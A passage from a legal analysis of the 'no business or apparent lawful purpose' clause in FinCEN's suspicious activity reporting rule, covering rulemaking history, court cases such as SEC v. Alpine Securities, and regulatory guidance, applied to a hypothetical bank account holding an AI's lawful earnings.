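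Finally, FinCEN added "or apparent lawful purpose" to the purpose part of the clause and spelled out the explanation test, which requires a bank to examine the available facts, including the "background and possible purpose" of the transaction. Those words closely resemble the FATF's advice to examine background and purpose. Adding "lawful" gives the narrow reading some support because it makes lawfulness part of the clause, but the change excludes transactions, such as family gifts, that would have met the draft's first alternative.

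FinCEN made all these changes in response to comments, some of which had asked for a link to wrongdoing, but it did not add any reference to a violation to the clause. It could have done so in a few words, for example by requiring that the transaction "may involve a violation of law". In the same document, it made a similar change to the category on criminal proceeds, adding the word "federal" after commenters asked which laws counted.

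### FinCEN's examples

The 1995 notice and the 1996 rule give the same examples, in two groups. In one group, the facts "may clearly indicate the need to report", as when a customer keeps making cash payments just below the amount that triggers a cash report, or repeatedly exchanges small bills for large ones. This group also includes a customer who refuses to give information the bank needs for its records, gives false information, or tries to cancel a transaction after learning that the bank will report it.

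The other group calls for "a more involved judgment":

- Transfers, payments or withdrawals are "not commensurate with the stated business" of the customer.
- Transfers arrive or leave without the normal identifying information, or in a way that suggests somebody is hiding where the money comes from or who is getting it.
- A customer repeatedly uses an account as a "temporary resting place" for money from several sources, without a clear business purpose.

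The examples about stated business and resting places support the broad reading. A florist who told the bank to expect $8,000 a month and receives $90,000 hasn't done anything that suggests a particular offense, and FinCEN didn't tell the bank to look for one. It wrote that the judgment extends to whether the facts, and what the bank knows of its customer, provide a reasonable explanation "that removes it from the suspicious category". Under the narrow reading, the florist's deposits would also leave that category if the bank had no explanation but saw no sign of a violation. FinCEN did not mention that possibility.

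All the examples are also familiar signs of money laundering or of avoiding a report. None is a merely eccentric transaction, so the list doesn't show that FinCEN considered a case like the woman with the $10,000. The list also has no example of money that comes in and stays. The account in the last example is suspicious because funds pass through it, which is nearly the opposite of a balance that only grows.

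Critics considered the rule very broad from the start. Testifying for the American Civil Liberties Union, Nojeim (1999, *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act*) told Congress that banks had to report every $5,000 transaction that was unusual for the customer and that they couldn't explain. He argued that many innocent transactions, if not most, would qualify, since $5,000 is unusual for most people and banks rarely know why their customers move money. He also called the 1992 statute a "blank check".

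Nojeim was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to make the rule sound as broad as possible. His examples of weddings, graduations and first cars are weak, because a bank can usually work out such purposes for itself, as the rule allows. Still, his testimony shows that within three years an informed opponent had read the clause as covering whatever was unusual and unexplained. FinCEN had estimated in 1996 that banks would file 15,000 reports a year under its rule. By Nojeim's figures, they filed 110,000 SARs in the first eighteen months, about 40 percent of them under the suspicious-transaction categories. Reports in those categories therefore came to nearly 30,000 a year, about twice the estimate.

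### Voluntary reports

In 1996, FinCEN added a second sentence to the rule's opening paragraph. It lets a bank file a report that the rule doesn't require if the bank "believes" that the suspicious transaction is relevant to a possible violation. FinCEN's two examples were a transaction under $5,000 and a customer's use of a safe deposit box. It had just removed safe deposit box use from the definition of "transaction" after banks protested.

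At first sight, this sentence favors the narrow reading. If a voluntary report needs a possible violation, it would be strange for a compulsory one to need less. If it did, a bank would have to report the woman with the $10,000, but this sentence would not permit the bank to report her if she moved only $100.

The difference in wording, however, supports the opposite reading. The rule on voluntary reports depends on what the bank *believes* about a possible violation, but the opening sentence on compulsory reports does not mention the bank's belief. That sentence requires banks to report suspicious transactions relevant to a possible violation "to the extent and in the manner required by this section", and the next paragraph sets out when a transaction "requires reporting". FinCEN said it added the words about extent to make clear that reporting "is required only to the extent specified in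 the rule". It also described this part of the rule as containing a general definition of "suspicious transaction".

The two sentences therefore set different tests. For a compulsory report, the bank applies the three categories. The sentence on voluntary reports lists no categories, so the test there is the bank's belief about a violation. This also explains the $100 case, because FinCEN had no need to invite banks to report small, odd transactions when nobody suspected anything.

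### Kisor and the meaning of the rule

A court might have to decide how much weight to give FinCEN's view of the clause. The governing case is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the Supreme Court kept but narrowed judges' deference to an agency's reading of its own rules. A judge must first try to settle the meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as text, structure, history and purpose. The judge may defer only if the rule is still genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable, is its official position, draws on its expertise and reflects its considered judgment. The judge may not defer to a new reading that takes the people the agency regulates by surprise, or to one made up for a lawsuit.

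FinCEN's 1996 explanation would do well on most of these points, since FinCEN published it with the rule, after public comment, on a subject it knows better than judges do. But a judge probably wouldn't reach the question of deference, because the structure of the rule already favors the broad reading. A transaction "requires reporting" if it meets the listed conditions, and those listed for the clause don't include suspicion of a violation.

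Even if a judge found the rule ambiguous, there would be little to defer to on customers whom the bank has good reason to think law-abiding. FinCEN's explanation doesn't address them, and the remark about "suspicions of possible illegality" suggests that FinCEN did not have them in mind. If FinCEN tried to penalize a bank for not reporting such a customer, the bank could argue that nobody had warned it. *Kisor* gives that argument some support, because the Court counted unfair surprise as a reason not to defer.

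### Loper Bright and the limits of the statute

Even if the broad reading of the rule is correct, FinCEN can only require what Congress has authorized. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. A recently founded bank could still sue over a rule from 1996, because the Court held in *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024) that the six-year period for challenging a federal rule starts when the rule first injures the challenger.

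*Loper Bright* lets agencies exercise some discretion where Congress has granted it. Under section 5318(g)(1), the Secretary "may" require reports of suspicious transactions, so the Treasury has discretion over which ones must be reported. It is much less clear that the Treasury may also decide what "suspicious" means.

Judges considered that question in 2026 lawsuits over a FinCEN rule on real estate. The rule required title companies and others to report almost every transfer of a home to a company or trust when no regulated lender was financing the purchase. FinCEN argued that such transfers are suspicious as a class. Fidelity National Title, an insurer, argued in its complaint that the statute authorizes reports only on suspicious transactions relevant to a possible violation, and that FinCEN had ignored that limit by requiring reports on millions of lawful sales.

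In February, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida upheld the rule in *Fidelity National Financial, Inc. v. Bessent*. According to *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule*, by the law firm Katten, the court held that suspicion need not have an individual basis and that FinCEN could rely on its experience with earlier, local reporting orders. If that is correct, the statute authorizes the clause on either reading, because a statute that lets FinCEN declare a whole class of house sales suspicious surely also lets it require reports on individual transactions that a bank has examined and can't explain.

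A month later, in *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas reached the opposite result and struck the rule down. Judge Jeremy Kernodle cited *Loper Bright* and gave FinCEN's view no deference. Using a dictionary definition that both sides accepted, he concluded that a transaction is suspicious if it tends to arouse the belief that "something [is] wrong", perhaps on slight evidence. He treated the word "suspicious" as a limit on FinCEN's power. He reasoned that criminals had bought houses without a mortgage but had also used nearly every other kind of transaction, and that people have ordinary reasons to pay cash, such as saving on interest. FinCEN expected at least 800,000 reports a year.

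*Flowers* is the harder precedent for FinCEN, so it is the better test of the broad reading. Judge Kernodle agreed with FinCEN that "suspicious" does not mean "unlawful", that FinCEN need not assess every transaction individually, and that a reporting rule may cover legitimate transactions. The clause is much easier to defend than the real estate rule because it applies only after somebody has noticed something odd about a transaction, and it requires no report if there is a reasonable explanation. Most transactions that look odd and have no reasonable explanation would make a sensible person think that something might be wrong.

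Most transactions that fit the clause also suggest a possible violation of law, but not all do. For example, a bank may be baffled by the way a woman moves her own $10,000 and still have no reason to think that she is doing anything wrong. If the clause covers her transaction, it goes beyond "suspicious" as Kernodle defined it. A court that followed *Flowers* would probably not strike down the clause for that reason. It could instead hold that her transaction isn't a "suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation" under the rule's opening sentence, which copies the statute.

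The opinion says little about the words "relevant to a possible violation", which can cover a transaction that is not itself a violation. A transfer between two companies may mean nothing to a bank yet be what an investigator needs to connect reports from three other banks. FinCEN made this point in 1996 about launderers who spread their business among banks. A bank's failure to see a violation is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

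FinCEN had also argued that about 42 percent of the transfers it tracked under its local orders involved people or companies already the subject of a SAR. Judge Kernodle replied in an aside that this did not prove much without more information, since institutions might have been overinclusive, either out of caution or because the reporting rules required it. On the broad reading of the clause, the rules do require overinclusive reporting, and a report under the clause may mean only that a bank couldn't explain something.

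These decisions conflict, and higher courts may settle the matter. Fidelity National Financial appealed to the Eleventh Circuit in April (*Notice of Appeal*, 2026), and FinCEN appealed the Texas ruling (*FinCEN Appeals Ruling Against Residential Real Estate Rule in Texas*). In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counted four lawsuits against the rule, of which FinCEN had won two and lost one, while the fourth was on hold. None of the lawsuits is about the clause, but an appeals court that defined "suspicious" would define the word the clause depends on.

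### The 2020 amendments

Congress has amended section 5318(g) several times without changing its central sentence. The most relevant amendments, in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, require the Treasury to set up streamlined and partly automated reporting for simple cases. The Treasury must set standards to ensure that these reports relate to suspicious transactions "relevant to potential violations of law". In setting those standards, it must consider several kinds of transaction, including certain transfers with "little or no apparent economic or business purpose" and, as a separate item, "transactions without lawful purposes".

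This is the closest Congress has come to writing the purpose limb into the statute. By listing the two separately, Congress recognized that a transfer can lack an economic purpose without having an unlawful one, and it still treated such transfers as potentially reportable. That counts against the argument that Congress never meant banks to report a transaction merely because it seemed pointless.

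The provision gives the broad reading only modest support, though. Congress wrote "certain" transfers, which implies that others don't qualify, and it put the list inside a standard about potential violations. The Treasury only has to consider the list. The provision is also about streamlined reports, so it doesn't redefine the general duty. It may have had little practical effect, too. In a June letter to FinCEN's director, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that the government had neglected the direction Congress set in the 2020 Act, and mentioned both the streamlined requirements and the filing thresholds.

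Other parts of the same amendments favor selective reporting. When the Treasury imposes a duty to report, it must weigh the burden on institutions against the benefit to agencies that fight financial crime. A bank's reports must also be "guided by" its compliance program, including its assessment of risk. Although these provisions make it easier to defend a bank that spends little time on unusual but harmless activity, they don't add a suspected violation to the conditions for filing.

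The section on legal protection creates a small problem for the narrow reading. It protects a bank that volunteers information about a "possible violation" or makes a disclosure under section 5318(g) or any other authority. On the narrow reading, the rule would not require a bank to report a transaction that was baffling but apparently lawful. A bank that reported one anyway would not be reporting something it thought was a possible violation, so it might still be protected, but it would have to argue for that protection. On the broad reading, the rule requires the report and the bank is clearly protected.

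### Which reading is stronger

The broad reading, that the clause doesn't require a suspected violation, fits the rule better. FinCEN made a suspected violation a condition for compulsory reports in the category on criminal proceeds, but not for those under the clause. It built the SAR system partly to collect reports that fell short of suspected crimes, and it refused when commenters asked it to require a link to wrongdoing. The narrow reading relies mainly on the phrase "possible violation" in the statute and the opening paragraph, and on FinCEN's remark about possible illegality. Those are better understood as explaining why the clause exists than as adding a condition that every bank must check.

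The phrase in the statute still has to mean something, and after *Loper Bright* a court won't let FinCEN decide otherwise. The most defensible position is that a bank need not suspect a violation to have a duty to file, but has no duty if the facts give it solid grounds to rule one out. Under this position, a bank that can't tell whether anything is wrong must report, whereas the narrow reading would let it stay silent. Only a bank that knows a good deal about its customer could safely decline to file.

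The exception will be small in practice, because a bank that has learned enough to rule out a violation has usually learned the explanation too. A "reasonable explanation" must also include some idea of innocence, since drug dealing would explain many deposits but would not excuse a bank from reporting them. That leaves the few customers whose money is clearly lawful but whose purpose is unknown.

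The woman with the $10,000 is one of them, and her bank could reasonably decide not to report her. It knows where the money came from, who controls it and where it goes each day. When lawful earnings pile up in an AI-run account, the bank may know as much about their source, but it knows less about who or what controls the money and nothing about where it will go. That bank would find it much harder to rule out a violation.

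## How courts have read the clause

Judges have rarely had to interpret the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause. The leading cases involve stockbrokers who ignored signs of securities fraud. The judges quoted or summarized the clause but could decide the cases without settling what it means.

Few disputes about SARs reach a ruling. Institutions accused of failing to report usually settle with the regulator. The law protects banks from customers who sue over a report, and because it covers voluntary reports too, a judge can dismiss the case without deciding whether the bank had to file. SARs also stay confidential in court. In the main case, against the broker Alpine Securities, the government filed its sample reports under seal, and the published opinions replace customers' names with letters. The law firm Paul, Weiss told clients in *Court Upholds SEC Authority and Finds Broker-Dealer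 Liable* (2019) that the case provided "rare judicial guidance" on filing SARs.

### Alpine's business

Alpine is a clearing broker. It settles trades, holds securities and keeps records for other brokers, which deal with the customers. The disputed trades were in penny stocks, which sell for less than $5 a share and often for a fraction of a cent.

Penny stocks are well suited to a fraud called "pump and dump". A fraudster acquires a large block of nearly worthless shares, promotes the stock with misleading claims, and sells the shares to the public at an inflated price. The fraudster must deposit the shares with a broker before selling them, so it makes sense to look for the fraud in large deposits of penny stock.

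FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, found that Alpine had filed no suspicious activity reports (SARs) for more than six months of 2011. Alpine said this was partly because its compliance officer had thought filing was optional. When Alpine did file, it relied on two templates. The shorter one contained little more than a statement that a customer had deposited a large quantity of a cheap stock. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, later reviewed 252 of Alpine's SARs and found that half left out important facts from Alpine's own files.

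The SEC sued Alpine in June 2017 under Rule 17a-8, a 1981 securities rule that requires brokers to follow the Treasury's BSA reporting rules. Alpine objected that the BSA punishes only negligent or willful failures. Judge Denise Cote, of the federal district court in Manhattan, replied that the SEC was enforcing its own rule, which has no such condition. Rule 17a-8 doesn't apply to banks, so a bank facing a penalty under the BSA itself might have a defense that Alpine lacked.

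### The sample reports

Because the SEC alleged several thousand violations, Cote invited both sides to start with examples. The SEC submitted 36 SARs. In March 2018, Cote ruled that 14 of them had inadequate narratives. The narrative is the part of the form where the filer explains what was suspicious. One of the 14 reported a deposit of more than 27 million shares but didn't mention that the customer had pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving counterfeiting.

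In March, Cote assumed without deciding that Alpine had a duty to file these 14 reports. She held that the SEC would have to prove the duty later, though she didn't expect that to be difficult.

She also found the SAR rule broad enough to be read in several ways, so she treated FinCEN's reasonable guidance as binding. A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor*, so a judge today couldn't defer merely because the rule is broad.

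### When Alpine had to file

Cote ruled on the rest of the SEC's claims in December 2018, in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2018). The largest group of claims concerned the narratives of 1,593 SARs, each about a penny-stock deposit worth at least $5,000. The SEC argued that Alpine had to report a large deposit if it involved any of six red flags or came from certain customers with a suspicious record.

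Cote accepted the red-flag test but limited it where the SEC hadn't shown that a fact was important enough to require a report. In the table, the "issuer" is the company whose stock the customer deposited.

| Red flag | SARs in dispute | When Cote found a violation without a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Related litigation | 675 | In 668 SARs; the others included one with a 14-year-old case against the issuer's chief executive |
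| Shell company or troubled stock | 241 | If the issuer had been a shell within the past year, or had problems such as a trading suspension |
| Promotion of the stock | 55 | If the promotion took place within six months of the deposit |
| Doubts about the issuer | 36 | In all of them, for facts such as an expired business license or a broken website |
| Thin trading | 700 | If the deposit exceeded 20 times the stock's average daily trading volume |
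| Foreign involvement | 289 | In all of them |

Some of these red flags are weak by themselves, since many honest companies have broken websites and many honest investors live abroad. They were enough here because a large deposit of penny stock was already risky. Congress and the regulators had warned about fraud in this market for decades, and Alpine didn't dispute the danger. It also accepted that all but one of the SEC's red flags were real warning signs. Another broker could contest these points.

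Cote did not hold that Alpine had to report a large deposit with no red flag. For one customer, whom she called Customer C, the SEC had no damaging facts about the deposits in question, but it pointed out that the customer often traded other stocks whose issuers had been in trouble with the authorities. Cote thought this left open whether Alpine had to file, except where Alpine itself had written that the deposit was potentially suspicious.

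The legal basis for all of this was the broker rule's fourth category, which covers the use of a broker "to facilitate criminal activity". When Cote set out the rule, she quoted the clause in full but didn't apply it to any transaction, so she never had to ask whether Alpine knew of a reasonable explanation. The bank rule has no such category, so if a bank's customer did something comparable with lawfully obtained money, the clause and any explanation the bank had found would matter much more.

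### What "reason to suspect" required

Cote treated "reason to suspect" as an objective standard. Alpine was liable if the facts required a report, even if it sincerely believed otherwise. Its efforts to improve its compliance program were no defense either. Alpine argued that the law punishes brokers for a poor program, not for missing a particular report, but Cote pointed out that under the rule a broker "shall file" reports.

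Alpine also wanted the SEC to meet the same standard for every SAR that police must meet to stop someone briefly, which is reasonable suspicion. Alpine said this required specific facts pointing to "a definable criminal activity". Cote saw no reason to apply a test for detaining people to a duty to file reports. She wrote that the system lets law enforcement monitor activity before anyone has determined that it is unlawful. The form offers boxes as vague as "securities fraud" and "other", so a broker presumably does not need to identify a precise offense.

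This somewhat supports the broad reading, under which the clause doesn't require a suspected violation. But Cote also said more than once that the duty is to report when there is reason to suspect criminal activity, and a bank arguing for the narrow reading could quote her. These passages are weak support for either reading, because Cote was applying a category that mentions criminal activity, and the clause doesn't mention it.

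Alpine's file on a $9,497 deposit showed that someone had paid to promote the stock, using companies with generic names. Alpine left this out of its SAR because it had found no connection between the promoter and its customer. Cote held that not knowing who was behind the companies didn't excuse the omission. A court could rule the same way against a bank that can't find out who controls an account, if the bank also had a recognized sign of fraud. Her ruling doesn't settle what happens when the missing information is the only problem.

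### The reports Alpine called voluntary

Alpine's best argument was that it hadn't been required to file many of these SARs. It kept a list of customers who needed closer supervision and filed reports on their deposits, which it said it did to give regulators useful information. If those reports were voluntary, Alpine could argue that the SEC had no grounds to penalize it for leaving information out of them.

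Cote replied that none of the reports was labeled voluntary, so the government had no way of knowing. She also thought it fair to infer that a transaction was suspicious enough to require a SAR if Alpine had filed one, because Alpine had a compliance program and was presumably trying to follow the rule.

That inference could penalize a cautious bank that files whenever it is in doubt. Each filing would be evidence that the bank had to file, so a report with too little detail might be a violation even where filing nothing would not have been. But Cote also required the SEC to show that Alpine's files contained a qualifying red flag or, for some customers, other grounds for suspicion.

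The SEC failed to show that Alpine had been obliged to file 251 SARs that the agency said were late. It offered as proof that Alpine had filed them on FINRA's instructions, but Judge Cote held that this wasn't enough. A bank could cite this part of the decision if an examiner had pressed it to report an odd account, because the examiner's demand would not prove that the rule required a report.

### Deposits followed by sales

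The SEC also objected that Alpine often reported a large deposit but filed no report when the customer went on to sell the shares. In one case, a customer deposited millions of shares in early February 2012, and Alpine reported the deposit a month later. Starting about two weeks after that report, the customer sold 87 percent of the shares in six transactions over fifteen days.

Cote held that Alpine had to report such sales too. The broker rule covers a "pattern of transactions", and FinCEN had described a large deposit of thinly traded penny stock, followed by systematic sales, as a warning sign of fraud and market manipulation. Alpine said that reporting every sale would flood regulators with thousands of SARs. Cote answered that one SAR can cover many transactions. The SEC had listed 3,568 individual sales, but she counted one missing report for each group of sales, for a total of at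 least 1,218.

The judge left four groups undecided because Alpine had raised a genuine question about whether the sales came too long after the deposit. So timing was part of what made the pattern suspicious, because someone running a pump and dump has to sell before the price collapses.

An account in which an AI's earnings build up looks different, because the money stays there. Under *Alpine*, an institution may have to consider transactions together, but a court would need some other reason to find this pattern suspicious, since no well-known type of fraud consists of earning money for work and leaving it unspent.

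### The penalty and the appeal

Cote found Alpine liable for 2,720 violations, including 496 for SARs whose supporting files it couldn't produce. The SEC dropped the claims she hadn't decided in its favor. It asked for a penalty of $22.7 million, while Alpine suggested between $80,000 and $720,000. Cote imposed $12 million after considering Alpine's finances.

The Second Circuit rejected Alpine's appeal in December 2020, in *United States Securities and Exchange Commission v. Alpine Securities Corporation*. Most of the opinion is about the SEC's authority. Alpine argued that only the Treasury could enforce the BSA's reporting rules. The court held that the SEC was enforcing securities law, that Rule 17a-8 was a reasonable use of the SEC's power, and that the SEC didn't have to invite public comment again each time the Treasury changed the underlying rules.

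The appeals court found Rule 17a-8 reasonable by applying *Chevron*, a doctrine of deference that the Supreme Court has since abandoned in *Loper Bright*. That change probably makes little difference to the result, because Congress expressly gave the SEC power to decide which reports brokers must make.

The Second Circuit also agreed that "reason to suspect" is objective. It quoted FinCEN's 2002 explanation of the standard and rejected Alpine's argument that the test was its own belief. It allowed the use of red flags to show what a reasonable broker would have noticed. Alpine complained that Cote had applied them mechanically, but the appeals court found that she had examined the reports and had ruled for Alpine where it raised a real factual dispute. Alpine also claimed to have filed reports that it didn't think it needed to file. Cote rejected that claim as vague and conclusory, and the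 appeals court upheld her decision.

The objective standard therefore has the authority of a federal appeals court, and a bank should expect the same standard because the bank rule uses the same words. Many of the details have less authority. The appeals court didn't separately discuss the limits of 20 times the trading volume or six months since a promotion, or the comparison with police stops. Those points are supported only by Cote's opinion, which other judges may follow but don't have to.

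The appeals court said even less about the clause than Cote did. It summarized the clause as covering a transaction that has no business or apparent lawful purpose, and left out both the part about transactions unusual for the customer and the condition that the institution knows of no reasonable explanation. The summary was shorthand in a background section, not a ruling that an institution must report a purposeless transaction even when it knows of a good explanation.

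### The Bloomfield case

An earlier case came from the SEC, which hears appeals from its own administrative judges. *In the Matter of Ronald S. Bloomfield* (2014) concerned Ronald Bloomfield and John Martin, two brokers at a small firm called Leeb, and their supervisor, Robert Gorgia.

Several of the brokers' accounts belonged to a stock promoter and his associates, some of whom regulators had already disciplined. These customers deposited shares in 115 obscure companies. Prices rose, often while spam emails promoted the stock, and the customers sold their shares for a total of $38.8 million. Another account sold $46.1 million of similar stock and wired more than $40 million of the proceeds to Liechtenstein. The firm that cleared Leeb's trades closed six accounts at the brokers' office and later stopped working with Leeb. Leeb still filed no SARs on these accounts.

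The SEC held that Leeb had broken the reporting rule and that all three men had helped it do so. It listed the rule's four categories, leaving out the part of the clause about transactions unusual for the customer, but didn't say which category applied. It relied on suspected illegality. Leeb had reason to suspect that customers were unlawfully selling unregistered securities, and the trading showed signs of market manipulation. The SEC therefore didn't need to decide whether a transaction with no apparent purpose would have been reportable by itself.

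The opinion mentions the lack of a purpose once, in a list of warning signs of money laundering taken from general industry guidance. One sign is a customer who has several accounts in the names of relatives or companies "for no apparent business or other purpose". In this list, the lack of a purpose is a clue to a crime, as it is under the narrow reading, but the SEC wasn't interpreting the clause when it repeated the list.

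Bloomfield and Martin took the case to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and lost in *Ronald Bloomfield v. SEC* (2016). The court considered only whether substantial evidence supported the SEC's findings on the SARs, and pointed to many red flags of potential securities violations. It did not interpret the clause and marked the decision as non-precedential.

### When there is no sign of fraud

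In both cases, the warning signs pointed to familiar kinds of wrongdoing, mostly securities fraud. Neither case settles whether an institution must report lawful activity that it can't explain. The 2026 rulings on FinCEN's real estate rule, which are not about the clause, don't settle this either.

Suppose a regulator accused a bank of failing to report an AI-run account. The account received monthly invoice payments from software companies. The bank had checked that the clients and the work were real, but nobody could say what the growing balance was for. Under *Alpine*, the bank couldn't defend itself by showing that it sincerely believed no report was necessary, or by insisting that the regulator name a specific crime.

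The regulator would also have trouble proving its case. The test in *Alpine* started with a type of transaction that everyone agreed was prone to fraud, and paying a software invoice isn't one. The regulator would also need evidence for its warning signs. Cote refused to rule for the SEC on companies that had stopped being shells long ago, because the SEC hadn't explained how long that history stays relevant. She also refused to treat a deposit of three times the daily trading volume as enough, because nothing supported that figure. If the regulator thought a balance had grown too large for no reason, it would have to explain why a reasonable bank would have found it suspicious.

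That could change even if the rule stays the same. A reasonable institution keeps up with what regulators publish, and Cote relied heavily on FinCEN's descriptions of suspicious trading. If FinCEN issued guidance that described unexplained earnings in AI-run accounts as a warning sign, a bank that ignored such earnings afterwards would be in a much weaker position.

The explanation test would remain the hardest part to predict. Cote wrote that a filer shouldn't weigh reassuring facts against troubling ones, but she was discussing what to include in a SAR that the broker had to file anyway. Under the clause, reassuring facts can remove the duty to file. A court would have to decide whether to judge the bank by the explanations it knew or by those it would have found with reasonable effort. The rule's wording favors judging the bank by what it knew. But Cote held in March 2018 that brokers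 can't put off reviewing a transaction indefinitely, and a court that took the same view of banks would probably expect them to make some effort to find an explanation. Neither approach would help the bank with the software invoices if the court wanted to know what the money was for as well as where it came from.

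## How regulators have read and enforced the clause

Courts have said little about the "no business or apparent lawful purpose" clause, so banks learn what it means mostly from examiners, FinCEN's guidance and the penalties other institutions pay. Examiners and FinCEN treat a missing explanation for a transaction as a reason to investigate, but FinCEN's large penalties have nearly always involved signs of crime as well.

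### The examiners' manual

In its manual, the FFIEC restates the clause almost word for word and doesn't define a business purpose, a lawful purpose or a reasonable explanation. It instead tells examiners that when a review of wire transfers turns up something unusual, the bank should check whether it is "consistent with the stated account purpose and expected activity". If it isn't, the bank may need to review its whole relationship with the customer before deciding whether to file a SAR.

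Under this approach, the purpose that matters is usually the one the customer gave for the account, rather than the purpose of each payment. If a customer tells the bank that a new account will receive income from a software business, every invoice payment fits that purpose, whatever the customer plans to do with the money.

The FFIEC also accepts that many odd transactions are harmless. An inheritance, a gift or the sale of a house can bring far more money into an account than usual, and the bank's software may flag it. The 30-day filing deadline starts when the bank has done an appropriate review and determined that the transaction is suspicious under the rule, not when the software flags it. Under the clause, that should mean after the bank has looked for an explanation and found none. A bank therefore has some time to call the customer and wait for an answer, as long as it finishes its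 review within a reasonable period.

The manual is less clear on whether there has to be a crime. The FFIEC writes that banks don't have to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, because that is law enforcement's job. This fits the broad reading of the clause. But the same passage says the duty to report covers activity that may involve money laundering, terrorist financing, violations of the BSA and certain other crimes, and it omits the clause, which appears earlier in the chapter. The FFIEC seems to assume that a suspicious transaction has a crime behind it, even if the bank can't tell which one. An examiner who worked from this passage would have little reason to search a bank's records for transactions that simply had no apparent purpose.

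The FFIEC also instructs examiners not to second-guess banks too much. In its manual, it calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on how a bank makes its decisions. If a bank has an established process, follows it and decides not to file, examiners shouldn't criticize it unless the failure to file is "significant or accompanied by evidence of bad faith". The FFIEC also asks banks to record their reasons, though regulators revised that advice in October 2025. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal on compliance programs would further discourage second-guessing.

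The FFIEC manual protects a bank that looks into an AI-run account, confirms where the money comes from and decides not to file a report. That protection is limited because the FFIEC doesn't define "significant" and the manual doesn't bind courts. In *Alpine*, a broker's sincere belief that it had no duty to file was no defense.

### Shell companies

FinCEN's work on shell companies deals with customers whose business a bank can't see. A shell company has no assets or operations of its own, and often exists only on paper. In the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group's *The SAR Activity Review* (2004), a publication by government agencies and the financial industry, FinCEN identified 397 SARs, filed between April 1996 and January 2004, that involved shell companies, Eastern European countries and accounts that banks hold with one another. The suspicious activity totaled almost $4 billion.

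FinCEN wrote that shell companies are "not illegal or improper", but that money launderers like them because the true owners can be almost impossible to identify. Its warning signs include an unusually high volume of wire transfers and payers with US addresses who send money from foreign banks. Another is that the bank cannot identify a company's US location, its officers or "the nature of the business".

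That last sign resembles the clause because it concerns what the bank has failed to find out. FinCEN cautioned that each sign may not be suspicious on its own, but that several together may be. A bank that couldn't work out what a company did would therefore have a reason to ask more questions, but wouldn't necessarily have to file a report.

A company run by an AI might look like a shell because it may have no premises, no employees and a director who knows little about its work. Unlike a shell, it would have operations, and a bank could look at its contracts, its clients and the software it had delivered.

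### What a bank should know about its customers

In a 2016 rule on due diligence, FinCEN connected the clause to the wider duty to know one's customers. The rule requires banks, brokers and some other institutions to understand the "nature and purpose" of their customer relationships. FinCEN reasoned that nobody can tell which transactions are abnormal for a customer without knowing why the customer has the account. It repeated that passage in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against the broker Canaccord Genuity.

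An institution's understanding of a customer can be quite basic. FinCEN wrote in 2016 that the type of customer or product may make an account's purpose obvious. Otherwise, the institution can consider the customer's income, net worth, occupation or past activity. In 2018, FinCEN described this information as a baseline, which might include the typical number of deposits in a month. If activity departs from the baseline, the institution may need to update what it knows about the customer.

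In 2010, FinCEN suggested going further for accounts that an institution has identified as risky, where due diligence may include steps to "reasonably understand the sources and uses of funds in the account". The word "uses" matters for an AI's savings, because a holder who can produce every invoice but can't say what the money is for has explained only the sources. The suggestion doesn't cover accounts the bank considers ordinary.

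Even for a risky account, guidance can't add a duty that the SAR rule doesn't contain. FinCEN would have to amend the rule, normally after inviting public comment, before it could require banks to report every account whose uses they didn't understand. Guidance can still affect a bank's duty indirectly, by changing what a reasonable bank would find suspicious.

In the Canaccord order, FinCEN also said that no single red flag is decisive. Institutions should consider the customer's history, whether there are several red flags, and whether the transactions are "in line with prevailing business practices". This last factor resembles the words about "the normal methods of financial commerce" that FinCEN deleted from the draft clause in 1996. An AI could look suspicious on this factor if it ran a lawful business in a way no human firm would, though that alone shouldn't be enough for a report.

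### Canaccord Genuity

FinCEN imposed an $80 million penalty on Canaccord on March 6, 2026, the largest BSA penalty against a broker-dealer at the time, according to Gibson Dunn. Canaccord was a market maker, meaning it publicly quoted prices for stocks and traded with anyone who accepted them. Between 2018 and 2022, it made nearly $70 billion of trades in stocks priced below $5.

Canaccord relied on automated reports to detect suspicious trading. Until late 2021, four employees, all with other duties, had to review more than 100 different reports, and they left some unread for up to four years. One of them shortened a report by trying "arbitrary numbers" as filters. When FINRA asked for evidence of the reviews, an employee falsified nearly 400 documents. FinCEN found that Canaccord had failed to file at least 160 SARs, and the firm admitted the facts.

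FinCEN quoted the broker version of the clause in full, along with the rule's other three categories, but didn't say which categories the missing SARs fell under. All three of its main examples involved securities fraud that authorities later charged. In one, shares in Oncology Pharma, a company with no revenue, rose from $0.42 to $50 in less than two months. Two promoters later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

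The case of Blue Eagle Lithium comes closer to the language of the clause. The company had been a pet-products business before it changed its name and said it had moved into mining. The SEC suspended trading in its shares for two weeks, partly because of "unusual and unexplained market activity". Canaccord's head of trading compliance recommended filing a SAR, but the firm never filed one. The SEC later accused eight people of manipulating this stock and others, and by its account the unexplained activity was an ordinary pump and dump.

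In the same order, FinCEN also criticized Canaccord's handling of two investment firms that had grown very quickly, a situation closer to that of an AI with a growing balance. One firm reported managing $28 million when it opened its account and more than $500 million about two years later. The other's total assets rose by over 400 percent in three years. Canaccord didn't investigate the first increase, and nothing in its files showed that it had considered the second when assessing the customer's risk.

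FinCEN evidently expects an institution to notice when a customer becomes much richer. But it presented these cases as failures of due diligence, and didn't argue that the growth itself required a SAR. Press reports also gave other reasons for concern, connecting the first firm's owner to investigations involving a Venezuelan under US sanctions and saying that the second firm's owner had helped wealthy Russians shield their assets.

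### TD Bank

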